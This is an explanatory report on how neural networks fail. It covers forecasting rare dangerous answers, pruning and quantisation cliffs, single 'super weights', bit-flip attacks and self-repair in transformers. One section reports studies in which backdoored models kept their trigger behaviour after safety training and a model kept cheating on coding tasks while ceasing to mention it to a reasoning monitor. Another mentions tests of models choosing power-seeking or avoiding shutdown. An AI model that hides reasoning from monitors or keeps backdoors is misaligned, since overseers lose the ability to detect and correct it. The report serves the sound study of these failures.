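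The researchers tested the forecasts on 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors of a large factor were often small in absolute terms.

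The forecasts were closer in a smaller test that counted any answer containing key information about the substance, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5, or 17 percentage points. Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for a model and measured how often it chose multiple-choice answers such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A model may act differently when it can do more than pick an option.

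This method comes closer to a crack's growth law than anything else researchers have proposed for networks. A developer can measure the elicitation probability as a precursor, use the fitted line to project it forward, and choose a critical level. In the example, the highest probability reaches 10 per cent after about 6,300 queries. If people send 1,000 such queries a day, a developer who makes the forecast after the first 1,000 has just over five days to act. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method this way, to estimate how much longer a model can stay in service at low risk.

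The resemblance is limited because a crack lengthens, while the model's weights stay the same and more queries only uncover weaknesses that were already there. Small errors in the fitted line also matter. If −ln p fell to 40 per cent of its value at each step instead of half, the five days would shrink to three. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, and they note that deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion a day, a service goes from 1,000 queries to a million in about a minute and a half, although only a few of those queries would concern any one danger.

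The method also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, much as stress corrosion broke the assumptions behind the approved pipes. Monitoring live queries and refitting the line would help with slow changes but not with a new kind of attack when it first appears.

### Training away the sign

All these signs can lose their value if developers train a model to stop producing them. The reliability engineer writing for MIRI worried about this because evident failures give operators something to investigate and fix. The essay notes that critics call training a model to pass tests for deception the "Most Forbidden Technique".

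Suppose 20 of 100 models would deceive their trainers and a test catches 18 of them. The developers retrain those 18 until they pass. If nine become honest and nine learn to hide the behaviour, 11 deceptive models remain, including the two the test missed. There are fewer deceptive models than before, but the test now catches none of them. Whether the retraining was worthwhile depends on how many of the 18 became honest, which the developers can't learn from the test.

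Experiments have shown that training can remove signs of a fault without removing the fault itself. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others deliberately trained models to misbehave when a particular phrase appeared. They then searched for other prompts that caused the bad behaviour and trained it away on those. The models behaved well on these prompts but still misbehaved when the original phrase appeared. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and others at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could detect it. When they penalised such reasoning heavily in training, the model continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it.

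These results show that concealment is possible but don't measure how common it is. Hubinger and others had deliberately put the bad behaviour into their models, and Baker and others found that mild penalties could reduce cheating at first. The usual reply to the engineer's argument is to train on some tests and keep others only for measurement. This helps if the two sets are different enough, but a model that learns to recognise tests in general could pass both. Baker and others recommended leaving a model's written reasoning out of the training penalties so that the monitor can still detect cheating, even though the model may then cheat more.

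## How much damage can a network's weights absorb?

Unfamiliar inputs don't change a network's weights. When researchers damage the weights, the network often keeps working, sometimes even after losing half of them. Neural networks have therefore had a partly deserved reputation for graceful degradation since the 1980s. But depending on which weights it loses, the same network can survive losing thousands or fail after losing one.

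### Spreading a word over many units

The reputation comes largely from connectionism, a movement in psychology and computer science that modelled the mind with networks of simple units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compared two ways of storing a word. A local representation uses one unit for each word, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity across many units, each of which takes part in representing many words.

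A small network learned to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words from their spelling. Each of the 20 units between the letters and the meanings was involved in many words. The trained network was right 99.9 per cent of the time. With any one of these units missing, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words. If each unit had stood for one word, losing a unit would have made the network get that word wrong every time, causing about 500 errors.

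Spreading a representation across many units helps because each unit supplies only a small part of the total. Suppose that 100 units each add 1 to the input of another unit, which switches on at 50. Any 50 of them can fail without effect, but the 51st failure switches it off. So a single answer can still fail suddenly, even when the representation is distributed. The average score falls smoothly because different answers fail after different amounts of damage.

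In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of a different word. Hinton and colleagues compared these errors with a reading disorder in which a patient sees "peach" and says "apricot". For an operator, such an error is a hidden failure, like the mislabelled fox.

### A memory that fails all at once

The physicist John Hopfield described a network in 1982 that shows both tolerance and sudden collapse. It stores memories as patterns of N units, each set to +1 or −1. The strength of the connection between units i and j is

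w_ij = (1/N) Σ x_i x_j

where the sum runs over the stored patterns. To recall a memory, the network starts from an incomplete version, and each unit repeatedly switches to the sign of its total input. The memory being recalled contributes 1 towards the correct sign. The other memories add random interference with a standard deviation of about √(P/N), where P is the number of memories.

With 1,000 units and 50 memories, the interference is typically 0.22 times the correct signal. It has to be about 4.5 times its usual size to flip a unit, which happens to about four units in a million. Deleting half of the connections at random halves the correct signal but also shrinks the interference, so about one unit in 1,300 goes wrong and the network still recalls its memories almost perfectly.

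Adding too many memories, by contrast, makes the network fail suddenly. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 that a large network of this kind can hold about 0.138N memories, or 138 in this example. Just below that limit, it still recalls each memory with under 2 per cent of the units wrong, but a slight excess makes it lose all of them, old and new, because each wrong unit adds interference that flips others.

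The two kinds of stress also interact. If the calculation is extended to a network missing half its connections, 120 memories exceed the limit, but 50 are still well within it. Before the damage, a network storing 120 memories and one storing 50 would both have recalled them well, so a recall test would hardly have shown which one had spare capacity.

### How many neurons may fail

An engineer would like to calculate in advance how much damage a network can absorb. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that might lose 50 to radiation over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to lose 50 neurons out of 150, so nobody can test them all.

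El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved a limit that needs no such tests. Consider a network with one layer of neurons whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest error the user can accept, ε′ the error of the undamaged network, and w the largest weight between any neuron and the output. The network can lose any N neurons, without retraining, if

N ≤ (ε − ε′)/w

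If the largest weight is w, one dead neuron changes the output by at most w, and N dead neurons change it by at most Nw. The network can tolerate these failures if Nw is no larger than the difference between the error the user accepts and the network's own error. If the user accepts an error of 0.1 and the network's own error is 0.04, that difference is 0.06, so any six neurons can fail when the largest weight is 0.01. If one weight is 0.07, the theorem no longer guarantees that the network can lose even one neuron.

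In a network with L layers, an error also passes through the later layers. If f_l neurons fail in layer l, the error at the output is at most

Σ f_l w_(L+1) Π K(N_k − f_k)w_k

The sum covers every layer l, and the product covers the layers k between l and the output. K is the steepest slope of the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output. N_k is the number of neurons in layer k, and w_k is the largest weight entering that layer. The last weight, w_(L+1), leads to the output. The network tolerates the failures if the sum is below ε − ε′.

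Each later layer can therefore multiply an error by K(N_k − f_k)w_k. With a slope of ¼, 100 working neurons and a largest weight of 0.1, this factor is 2.5, so four layers can multiply the error by about 39. Reducing the largest weight to 0.02 lowers the factor to 0.5, and four layers then shrink the error to at most a sixteenth of its original size.

This is a worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction through the largest weights. For a network of 32 layers with 4,096 neurons each, a slope of 1 and a largest weight of 0.1, the possible amplification from the first layer is about 10⁸¹, which is too large to be useful. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the largest weight with the average to estimate typical damage, and tested the idea on small networks, including some that read handwritten digits. They recommend small, evenly spread weights.

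The theorem also distinguishes a neuron that stops sending values from one that sends wrong values. If the wrong values can be arbitrarily large, no network can tolerate even one such neuron. The silent data corruption described earlier can produce very large values. In a common 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is far more harmful than deleting the weight.

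### Choosing which weights to remove

Pruning is deliberate damage, and developers choose the weights they expect to miss least. Optimal Brain Damage, a method that LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1990, estimates how much the network's error will rise if a weight w is set to zero:

s = ½hw²

Here h is the curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises as the weight moves away from its trained value. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.01 scores 0.00125. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 2 scores 0.01, so removing it would do eight times as much harm, though it is a fifth of the size. LeCun and his colleagues used the method to help cut a digit-reading network to a quarter of its original parameters, with slightly better accuracy. The formula treats each weight separately, so it becomes less reliable as more weights are removed.

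SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh introduced in 2023, adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each one it removes. It deleted 60 per cent of the 175 billion weights in the language model OPT-175B with little loss in performance and no retraining. Deleting the smallest weights instead seriously damaged the model once more than about 10 per cent of its weights were gone.

Researchers usually measure that damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Sun and others proposed a simpler method called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Published results for LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, show how the loss speeds up:

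| Weights removed by Wanda | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 |
| 50% | 7.3 |
| 60% | about 11 |
| 70% | 86 |

How much damage a network can absorb depends on how much loss of performance its user will accept. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) defines the limit as the compression that raises a network's loss by a chosen amount. For LLaMA-7B, a user who accepts a perplexity of 8 could remove half the weights, and one who accepts 12 could remove 60 per cent. Neither user could safely use the effect of removing the first half to predict the effect of removing 70 per cent.

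Newer work finds similar cliffs. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) reports them in two types of image network, under several pruning methods, and traces the collapse to changes in a few critical components. *CoCurve* (2026) removes 10 to 50 per cent of each language model it tests, the largest of which has 70 billion weights. It marks some results as a failure regime, where output is so poor that comparing methods means little.

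### Removing whole layers

Gromov and others (2024) removed whole layers, a much larger unit than single weights. They chose the block of consecutive layers that least changed the data passing through it, deleted it, and briefly retrained the rest. Models in the Llama 2 family kept most of their score on multiple-choice questions until 45 to 55 per cent of their layers were gone, then dropped to the level of guessing. Mistral 7B reached this point at about 35 per cent and the Qwen models at about 20.

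Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, offer an explanation for why models fail when too many layers are removed. They measured which answer a model favoured after each layer. Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, on average favoured wrong answers until layer 18 and the correct answer from then on. In Qwen3-4B this transition happened at layer 30 of 36. The models could lose many layers after the transition because the answer was already settled, but once pruning reached the earlier layers, they never came to favour the correct answer. Models with an earlier transition tolerated more pruning. The correlation between the transition layer and the breaking point was −0.96, although the study covered only three models.

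Retraining partly restored Llama3-8B after it lost 12 layers but could not restore the transition after it lost 13.

Benchmark scores after removing one or two layers from Llama3-8B show that some early layers are more fragile than others. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, MMLU contains exam questions, and PIQA tests physical common sense.

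| Layers removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68% | 64% | 80% |
| 17 | 47% | 57% | 81% |
| 19 | 72% | 65% | 80% |
| 17 and 18 | 38% | 41% | 77% |

Layer 16 also comes before the transition, yet removing it did little harm, so the division into a fragile early part and a robust late part is too simple. The choice of test matters as much as the choice of layer, since damage that nearly halved the HellaSwag score barely changed the PIQA score.

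Shi and colleagues also found that a model could fail completely while most of its internal activity still resembled the original's. With half of Llama3-8B's layers removed, the average activity in the last remaining layer was most like that of layer 24 in the full model, but the activity at the position where the model produces its answer was most like that of layer 9. A monitor that compared only average activity would have missed the failure.

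### Steep curves and phase transitions

Several researchers describe these cliffs as phase transitions, like water freezing at 0°C. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, use statistical physics to study weight removal and report a sharp transition from weights functioning together to disordered failure. According to *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026), Ma and others base a theory of such transitions on three kinds of redundancy: spare components, spare numerical precision, and patterns that allow the weights to be described with fewer numbers.

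A steep curve alone is weak evidence for a phase transition. In a physical phase transition, the change becomes sharper as the system grows, as it does in Hopfield's network. A multiple-choice score can also drop steeply when the underlying change is smooth, because the model is marked right as long as it ranks the correct answer first. Gromov and others saw that after retraining, their models' error in predicting the next word rose steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where the question-answering scores collapsed.

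That steady rise could be a useful warning sign, since it begins before the collapse. But the breaking points ranged from about 20 to 55 per cent of layers, so an engineer would have to find the critical level for each model by breaking a copy. This is easier for a network than for a coolant pipe because networks are easy to copy.

### Noise and rounding

Damage can also change every weight a little. Hinton and colleagues added random noise to all the connections of the 20 middle units in their network, and accuracy fell from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. When retrained, the network relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them. Accuracy improved even on words left out of the retraining, because every connection helped to store every word.

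The most common small change to a network's weights today is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7. A 4-bit grid with whole-number levels from −7 to 7 has steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. With 3 bits and levels from −3 to 3, the steps grow to about 0.23.

Rounding errors often cancel out. If a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1, and each weight is wrong by up to 0.05 in a random direction, the total error is typically about 1.8. If every weight were off by the full 0.05 in the same direction, the total error would be about 205.

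Frantar and others showed in 2022 how much the rounding method matters. Their method, GPTQ, rounds the weights in turn and adjusts those still to come so that the errors partly cancel. These are the perplexities they reported for OPT-175B:

| Method | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round each weight to the nearest level | 8.3 | 10.5 | about 7,300 |
| GPTQ | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.7 |

With simple rounding, removing one more bit per weight made a usable model useless. GPTQ could remove more bits before the model failed, so the limit depends on both the model and the rounding method.

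Evidence on whether larger models tolerate compression better is mixed. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) tested 12 language models and found that the larger ones coped much better with the extra uncertainty that compression caused. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues found the opposite for one narrow skill, picking the right name from a sentence. They rounded only the name-retrieving components to 4 bits, then measured how much of the lost contribution reached the output and how much other components made up for. The share that reached the output was 55 per cent in a model with 410 million weights and 91 per cent in one with 12 billion.

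The findings can both be true, because a large model may have more spare capacity overall and still depend heavily on certain components for a particular skill. Gupta and colleagues studied only simple sentences and simulated the rounding, so their result is a reason to test large models directly rather than evidence that such models are generally fragile.

### One weight in seven billion

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu and others, 2024) reports the most extreme case of concentrated damage. Removing a single weight from LLaMA-7B raised perplexity from 5.7 to about 1,200 and cut average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 70 to 35 per cent, close to guessing. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights raised perplexity only to 6.1.

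The weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies a large input and produces an enormous value. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, so this value persists through the later layers. Without this value, the model becomes several times more likely to choose common words such as "the". When Yu and others deleted the weight but restored the enormous value by hand, the model recovered 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

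Yu and others found at most six such weights in any model they examined. Random testing would almost certainly miss them. Deleting 1,000 randomly chosen weights from LLaMA-7B, one at a time, would have about a one in seven million chance of including the essential one. Yu and others found it by running the model once and looking for the enormous value.

Very large weights also cause some failures of simple rounding. If one weight of 7 joins the group whose largest weight was 0.7, the 4-bit steps grow from 0.1 to 1, and every weight smaller than 0.5 becomes zero. Storing the large weight separately at full precision avoids much of this damage.

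Rakin and others showed in 2019 that an attacker could cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent by flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of the 93 million that stored its weights. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network stored each weight in 8 bits, which limits how far a single flip can change a value, but this did not prevent the attack. As with adversarial pictures, tolerance of random changes is poor evidence that a network will tolerate chosen ones.

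### Damage that the usual score misses

A compressed model can keep its score and still change its behaviour. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after compression may have lost five correct answers and gained five others. Gupta and colleagues cite Dutta and others (2024), who found such exchanges in models whose accuracy was similar before and after compression. They also cite Duan (2026), who stored each weight of Gemma-2-2B in 7 bits. Perplexity improved slightly, but 18.7 per cent of the active features, the internal patterns that Duan's tool could identify, had deteriorated.

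A network's confidence can change separately from its accuracy. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* measured how long a model's list of possible answers had to be to be reasonably sure of including the right one. Compression often affected the length of this list differently from accuracy, and the length tended to jump at a threshold. A compressed model could therefore pass an accuracy test even though its confidence had become a worse guide to when a person should check its answers.

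A claim that a network tolerates damage is incomplete unless it states how much damage, whether the damage is random or concentrated, and which test score is supposed to stay steady. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) note in *UniComp* that earlier comparisons of compression methods relied mainly on tests of knowledge. A developer who compresses a model to run on cheaper chips can't rely on those comparisons if the safety case depends on something else, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The developer would have to test the compressed model for that again.

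## Why does removing part of a network often do little harm?

Researchers can switch off part of a language model in the middle of a calculation, without retraining or adjusting anything else, and the answer often hardly changes. One reason is how the layers are connected, and another is that later layers compensate for the missing part.

### A running sum

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design in which every layer reads a shared list of numbers and adds to it. The list is called the residual stream, and the model keeps one for each token (a word or piece of a word). It starts as a code for the token. Layer l then updates it as follows:

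z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here z is the stream. The attention layer's output, a_l, brings in information from earlier tokens. An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and can each copy different information. The MLP layer's output, m_l, comes from a block of ordinary neurons that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and calculates a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

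The final stream is the starting code plus everything the layers have added. If someone deletes layer 10, layer 11 still receives most of its usual input. In a network without a running sum, layer 11 would receive only layer 10's output, so deleting layer 10 would give it a kind of input it had never processed in training.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a 2016 experiment by Veit and others on image networks, in which only the networks with a running sum still worked well after losing layers. When the 2023 researchers repeated the test on a transformer, only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

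Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting text, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping does limited harm because each layer adds its output to a running total, and a sum is the same in either order. The damage comes only from each layer receiving a slightly different input. Still, losing 28 per cent of a model's accuracy would be serious for most users.

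### Direct and total effects

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much it adds to the score of the right answer. To find its total effect, they ablate the component, rerun the rest of the model, and measure how far the score falls.

Suppose a head adds 2 units to the right answer's score. If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the score by 2. If the score falls by only 0.8, the self-repair is the other 1.2, or 60 per cent of the loss, which later parts of the model have made up.

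*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts in a language model with 7 billion weights. One might expect the total effect to be larger, because later layers may need the missing output.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear example came from a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John met for lunch, and John gave a drink to". The model preferred the correct name, in this case "Mary", in 99.3 per cent of such sentences.

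Wang and colleagues traced this skill to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. When the team ablated the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups work. The margin between the scores of the right and wrong names was 2.57 in the intact model. Removing all three name movers lowered it only to 2.29, a loss of 11 per cent, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held those heads at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

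McGrath and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in a model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

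Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. This model was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, though dropout may have strengthened the backups in other models.

### Opposition that weakens

Some self-repair happens because a component that was lowering the right answer's score stops doing so. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained one head of this kind in GPT-2 small. Take the sentence "All's fair in love and":

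1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", because the word has already appeared.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

This helps on ordinary text because the model often predicts too confidently that a word will repeat. In the sentence about Mary and John, however, the repeated word is the right answer, and the head still lowers its score. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the head has less to suppress and part of the lost score returns. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task.

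The backup heads respond differently. They attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it. Without the name movers, they attend to it more, so they copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that controls this, but it was mostly not the part of the name movers' output that raises the score of "Mary".

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found individual neurons that also counteract a head's output. Suppose a head adds 10 units to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7, leaving a net contribution of 3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. The measured self-repair is 7, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

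A few neurons often provided much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final layer, made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested. Protecting a short list of neurons therefore wouldn't preserve the network's ability to compensate.

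### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair that comes from arithmetic. Before a transformer calculates its scores, it divides the stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose the stream has two numbers, (6, 8), and the first supports the right answer. The stream's length is √(6² + 8²), or 10, so the normalised reading for the right answer is 0.60.

Removing a head that supplied 3 of the 6 units changes the stream to (3, 8) and shrinks its length from 10 to √73, or 8.54. If the model still divided by 10, the reading would be 0.30, but dividing by 8.54 gives 0.35. Rescaling has restored 0.05 of the expected drop of 0.30, or 17 per cent, although nothing in the model has replaced the head.

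The other number has also risen, from 0.80 to 0.94. Rescaling enlarges everything that remains in the stream, including support for wrong answers. It can restore some of the right answer's score, but it can't return that answer to first place if the damage has moved it to second.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that, in many layers, rescaling made up for an average of about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They called this a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to get a sensible average.

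Their wider tests also show why a single figure for self-repair can mislead. They ablated individual heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the later parts overcompensated for the missing head, so the model did better without it. A head with 70 per cent self-repair on average might therefore have none on a particular sentence.

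### What to put in the missing part's place

An ablation has to replace a component's output with something, and the choice can affect the result. Researchers commonly use one of these:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output the component gave on a different input.

Replacing a head's output with zero can give later layers an input far from anything they received in training. Suppose the output is 11 when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John". Replacing it with their average, 10, removes the information about the name, but replacing it with 0 also removes a steady 10 units that later layers may rely on. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used averages instead.

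After finding the effect of rescaling, Rushing and Nanda warned that other apparent repairs might also be side effects of giving a model internal values that no real input would produce. They had at first assumed that models were repairing themselves "intentionally". On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, zero ablation shrank the residual stream in all cases, mean ablation in 99 per cent and resample ablation in 91 per cent. All three methods can therefore produce some repair by rescaling.

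Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) make a broader objection. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in only one fact, so they could measure an ablation against the natural difference between the two statements. One or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of each model's preference for the right verdict.

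Suppose the neuron's value is 5 for the true statement and 3 for the false one. The midpoint is 4, and each natural value is 1 unit away from it. The "dose" is the distance from the midpoint in these units:

| Replacement | Neuron's value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None (true statement) | 5 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Value from the false statement | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Only replacing the neuron's two values with their midpoint removes the signal. Replacing them with zero reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. Mean ablation can also reverse and amplify a signal. If another pair has values of 4.6 and 4.4, replacing both with an overall average of 4 gives a dose of −5, which means the signal is reversed and five times as strong. Two researchers who both report that they "removed" a neuron may therefore have changed the model in very different ways.

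Ahmad and colleagues found that many later components respond to the dose roughly in a straight line:

E = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution to the right verdict, λ is the dose, and "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the ablated neuron. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens. For example, with an own contribution of 0 and a γ of −2, it contributes −2 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and +2 after a full swap. A researcher would measure 2 units of repair at the midpoint and 4 after a full swap, although the same rule applies in both experiments.

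Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these had a negative γ. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well. On this account, self-repair is a response that is always present, and ablation only exposes it. The evidence comes mainly from one simple task. The straight line holds only between the natural values for true and false, and zero ablation can fall well outside that range.

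### Evidence that some repair is real

Gong and colleagues tested whether self-repair in GPT-2 small is only a general reaction to strange internal values. If it were, any equally disruptive ablation should bring out the same backup heads. They ranked heads by how much more each one mattered after the name movers were removed, and a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. When they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, whose removal did about as much damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

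They also repeated the original test with the rescaling factors fixed at their normal values. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their extra importance, so rescaling alone can't explain them. The ranking also became more accurate. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response they examined. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30 per cent, because swapping one neuron's value for another natural value doesn't necessarily shrink the stream much.

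In their 2026 studies, Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that they already respond to the name movers in the intact model. The measurements fit the second description better. The backups contributed 0.57 before any damage, and their contribution grew as the researchers removed more name movers, whereas dormant backups would have contributed nothing until they switched on. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in this task also followed their straight line.

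Networks can also compensate for damage other than ablation. When Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round name-retrieving heads to 4 bits, other components made up for part of the loss. In a separate test, they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Other components contributed more after the removal, which accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 units of repair, not counting any effect of weaker suppression or rescaling.

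Larger models do not necessarily repair themselves better. In those rounding tests, the model with 12 billion weights made up for much less of the loss than the one with 410 million. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is still uncertain how much the commercial models repair themselves.

### Testing parts that cover for each other

If a fault silences one head during a calculation, compensation by other heads may still give the user the right answer. But the user also has no sign that anything is wrong, as with a hidden failure in a machine. After GPT-2 small loses its name mover heads, a fault in the backup heads does far more harm than it would have before. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of removing each separately.

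An operator can detect accidental changes to the stored weights without testing the model's answers, by comparing the weights with an intact copy. This comparison won't reveal a chip that miscalculates while the stored weights are sound, or show a developer who has changed the weights on purpose how much reserve is left.

Self-repair is a bigger problem when researchers use ablation to find out what a component does. Someone who removed the three name movers and saw an 11 per cent loss might conclude that they hardly matter, although they do most of the copying in the intact model. The backups are also easy to miss. Gong and colleagues proved that a backup with no effect in the intact model can look exactly like an irrelevant part until someone removes the component it backs up.

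Suppose developers want to disable a dangerous skill and find three heads that carry it. They ablate the heads, and the skill largely disappears on their test questions. Because self-repair varies between prompts, other heads may still restore the skill on different questions. If the skill hardly weakens, the developers may mistakenly conclude that the three heads don't carry it. In either case, they need to search again, with the heads removed, for parts that have become important.

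Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but these make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues' method needs only about two tests per remaining head, once the researcher has chosen which heads to remove first. It worked well for the name movers, but on a wider range of tasks its ranking agreed only weakly with the measured repair, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If the method finds no backups, that is therefore limited evidence that there are none.

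It is also unclear why models have this reserve, since they don't normally lose heads in use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that still work without it, but they call this conjecture. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers each refine the current prediction, so a later layer does a job if an earlier one hasn't. They also note evidence against this, including that some heads with basic jobs don't seem to have backups.

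Aircraft designers decide which parts must take over when a neighbour breaks, and calculate the load those parts must carry. Nobody set such a requirement for the backups in GPT-2 small. Developers who want to rely on similar backups in another model would have to measure them for each task and kind of damage that their safety case covers.

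## Does tolerance of internal damage protect against unfamiliar inputs?

A bridge that can lose a cable without sagging can probably also carry an unusually heavy lorry, because the same spare strength helps with both. The same reasoning may not apply to neural networks. A network that still works after losing half its weights seems to have spare capacity, but its performance may not decline gradually when it receives unfamiliar inputs.

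Tolerance of internal damage does not guarantee protection against unfamiliar inputs. Researchers usually measure damage tolerance on familiar inputs, for which training has taught many parts of the network to support the right answer. An unfamiliar input can mislead all those parts at once. Suppose ten parts of a network each add 1 point to the score for "cow" when they detect grass, and the network answers "cow" at 5 points or more. Any five parts can fail and the network will still recognise a cow in a field. But a cow on a beach scores 0 even when all ten parts work, and adding another 90 parts of the same kind would not help. Similarly, Ariane 5's backup navigation unit did not help because it ran the same software as the main unit and failed in the same way.

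Damage can also use up a margin that would have protected the network against a mild shift. In the earlier example of pictures in fog, suppose the pictures start an average of 3 units from the decision boundary and pruning moves them all 0.5 closer. Accuracy on clear pictures falls from 99.9 to 99.4 per cent. If fog moves every picture 2.5 units closer, the intact network is right 69 per cent of the time and the pruned one 50 per cent, so pruning lowers accuracy by 19 points in fog, compared with half a point on clear pictures.

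### What pruned image networks lose

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 30 times at each level of pruning to separate the effects of pruning from chance differences between training runs. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed significantly more or less than the network's overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the 30 pruned networks and the 30 intact ones had different most common answers.

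| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Pictures with a new usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

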